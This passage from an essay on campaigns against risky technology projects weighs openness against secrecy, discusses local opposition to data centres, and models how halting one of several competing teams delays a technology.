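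For people who fear the research, this kind of openness may be worse than secrecy, because a campaign can't withdraw a published model or a published recipe for a more contagious virus. Closing a secret project may keep its results from spreading.

### What openness exposes

Openness also gives critics information they can use. Muse could list the grants to AI safety groups because the Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes them, while nobody can make a similar list for Innovation Council. The lobbyists who attacked NIH researchers in 2003 apparently found them by searching a public database. Critics began objecting to DEEP VZN within weeks of its public announcement, before anyone had collected a virus. If USAID had run the programme in secret, it might have lasted longer.

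Secrecy can fail just as badly when a project needs local consent. In Peculiar, Missouri, a data centre developer required non-disclosure agreements that prevented elected representatives from giving residents details of the project. Pi and colleagues, who include the dispute among their 43 cases, report that residents objected to the lack of consultation as well as to the effects on land and the environment. Local activists blocked the development. Agreements like these stop officials from answering questions, so residents who hear an alarming story can't find out from them whether it's true.

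Other places have also turned against data centres. The Tech Oversight Project reported that in June 2026, 86 per cent of voters in Monterey Park, a Californian city of 62,000, approved a permanent ban. Non-disclosure agreements can't explain all of this opposition, because people also dislike higher electricity bills and heavy water use. A fully open developer would still have to answer those complaints.

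OpenAI offered a different explanation the same month. It had found a group of ChatGPT accounts originating in China that wrote English posts blaming data centres for rising electricity costs, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026). The accounts may well have been trying to hold back American AI, but that doesn't show they caused the opposition to data centres. OpenAI also has an interest in this explanation, since it needs the data centres.

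A project that depends on residents or patients probably gains from openness, because they will eventually notice it and resent the secrecy. A project that needs only a few funders can often do better by staying quiet, at least until someone leaks information about it.

### When one team among several stops

Even a successful campaign against one project may achieve little if others are close behind. One reader of *Snowdenizing UFAI* objected, "What good would a Snowden do? The research would continue". Pi and colleagues found that AI systems could reappear elsewhere after an institution had abandoned them.

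Suppose three teams are trying to build the same dangerous technology and would finish in 24, 26 and 30 months. If campaigners stop the first team and nothing else changes, the technology is delayed by two months, until the second team finishes. Stopping the second or third team instead causes no delay, because the first still finishes in month 24.

| Campaign's result | First completion | Time gained |
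|---|---|---|
| No effect | Month 24 | None |
| First team stops | Month 26 | 2 months |
| First two teams stop | Month 30 | 6 months |
| All three lose six months | Month 30 | 6 months |

Delaying all three teams by six months gains as much time as permanently closing the first two. Each team also gives up much less, so its investors and staff have less reason to resist. But delaying everyone requires an agreement between rivals or a law, and Dossier calls this a cartel. The counter-campaign has therefore concentrated on the kind of slowdown that would gain the most time.

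The example assumes that every team will succeed, which makes closing one of them look less useful than it may be. If each of the three teams independently had a 50 per cent chance of finishing, the chance that at least one would finish would be 87.5 per cent. Closing the first team would lower that to 75 per cent. A campaign against a single project makes more sense when the technology is difficult and few people are attempting it, as with mirror life.

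It also assumes that the teams don't affect one another, but engineers from a disgraced company may join a competitor, and an open project leaves behind code that others can use. If the second team hired enough of the first team's engineers to save three months, it would finish in month 23, a month earlier than the first team would have finished without the campaign.
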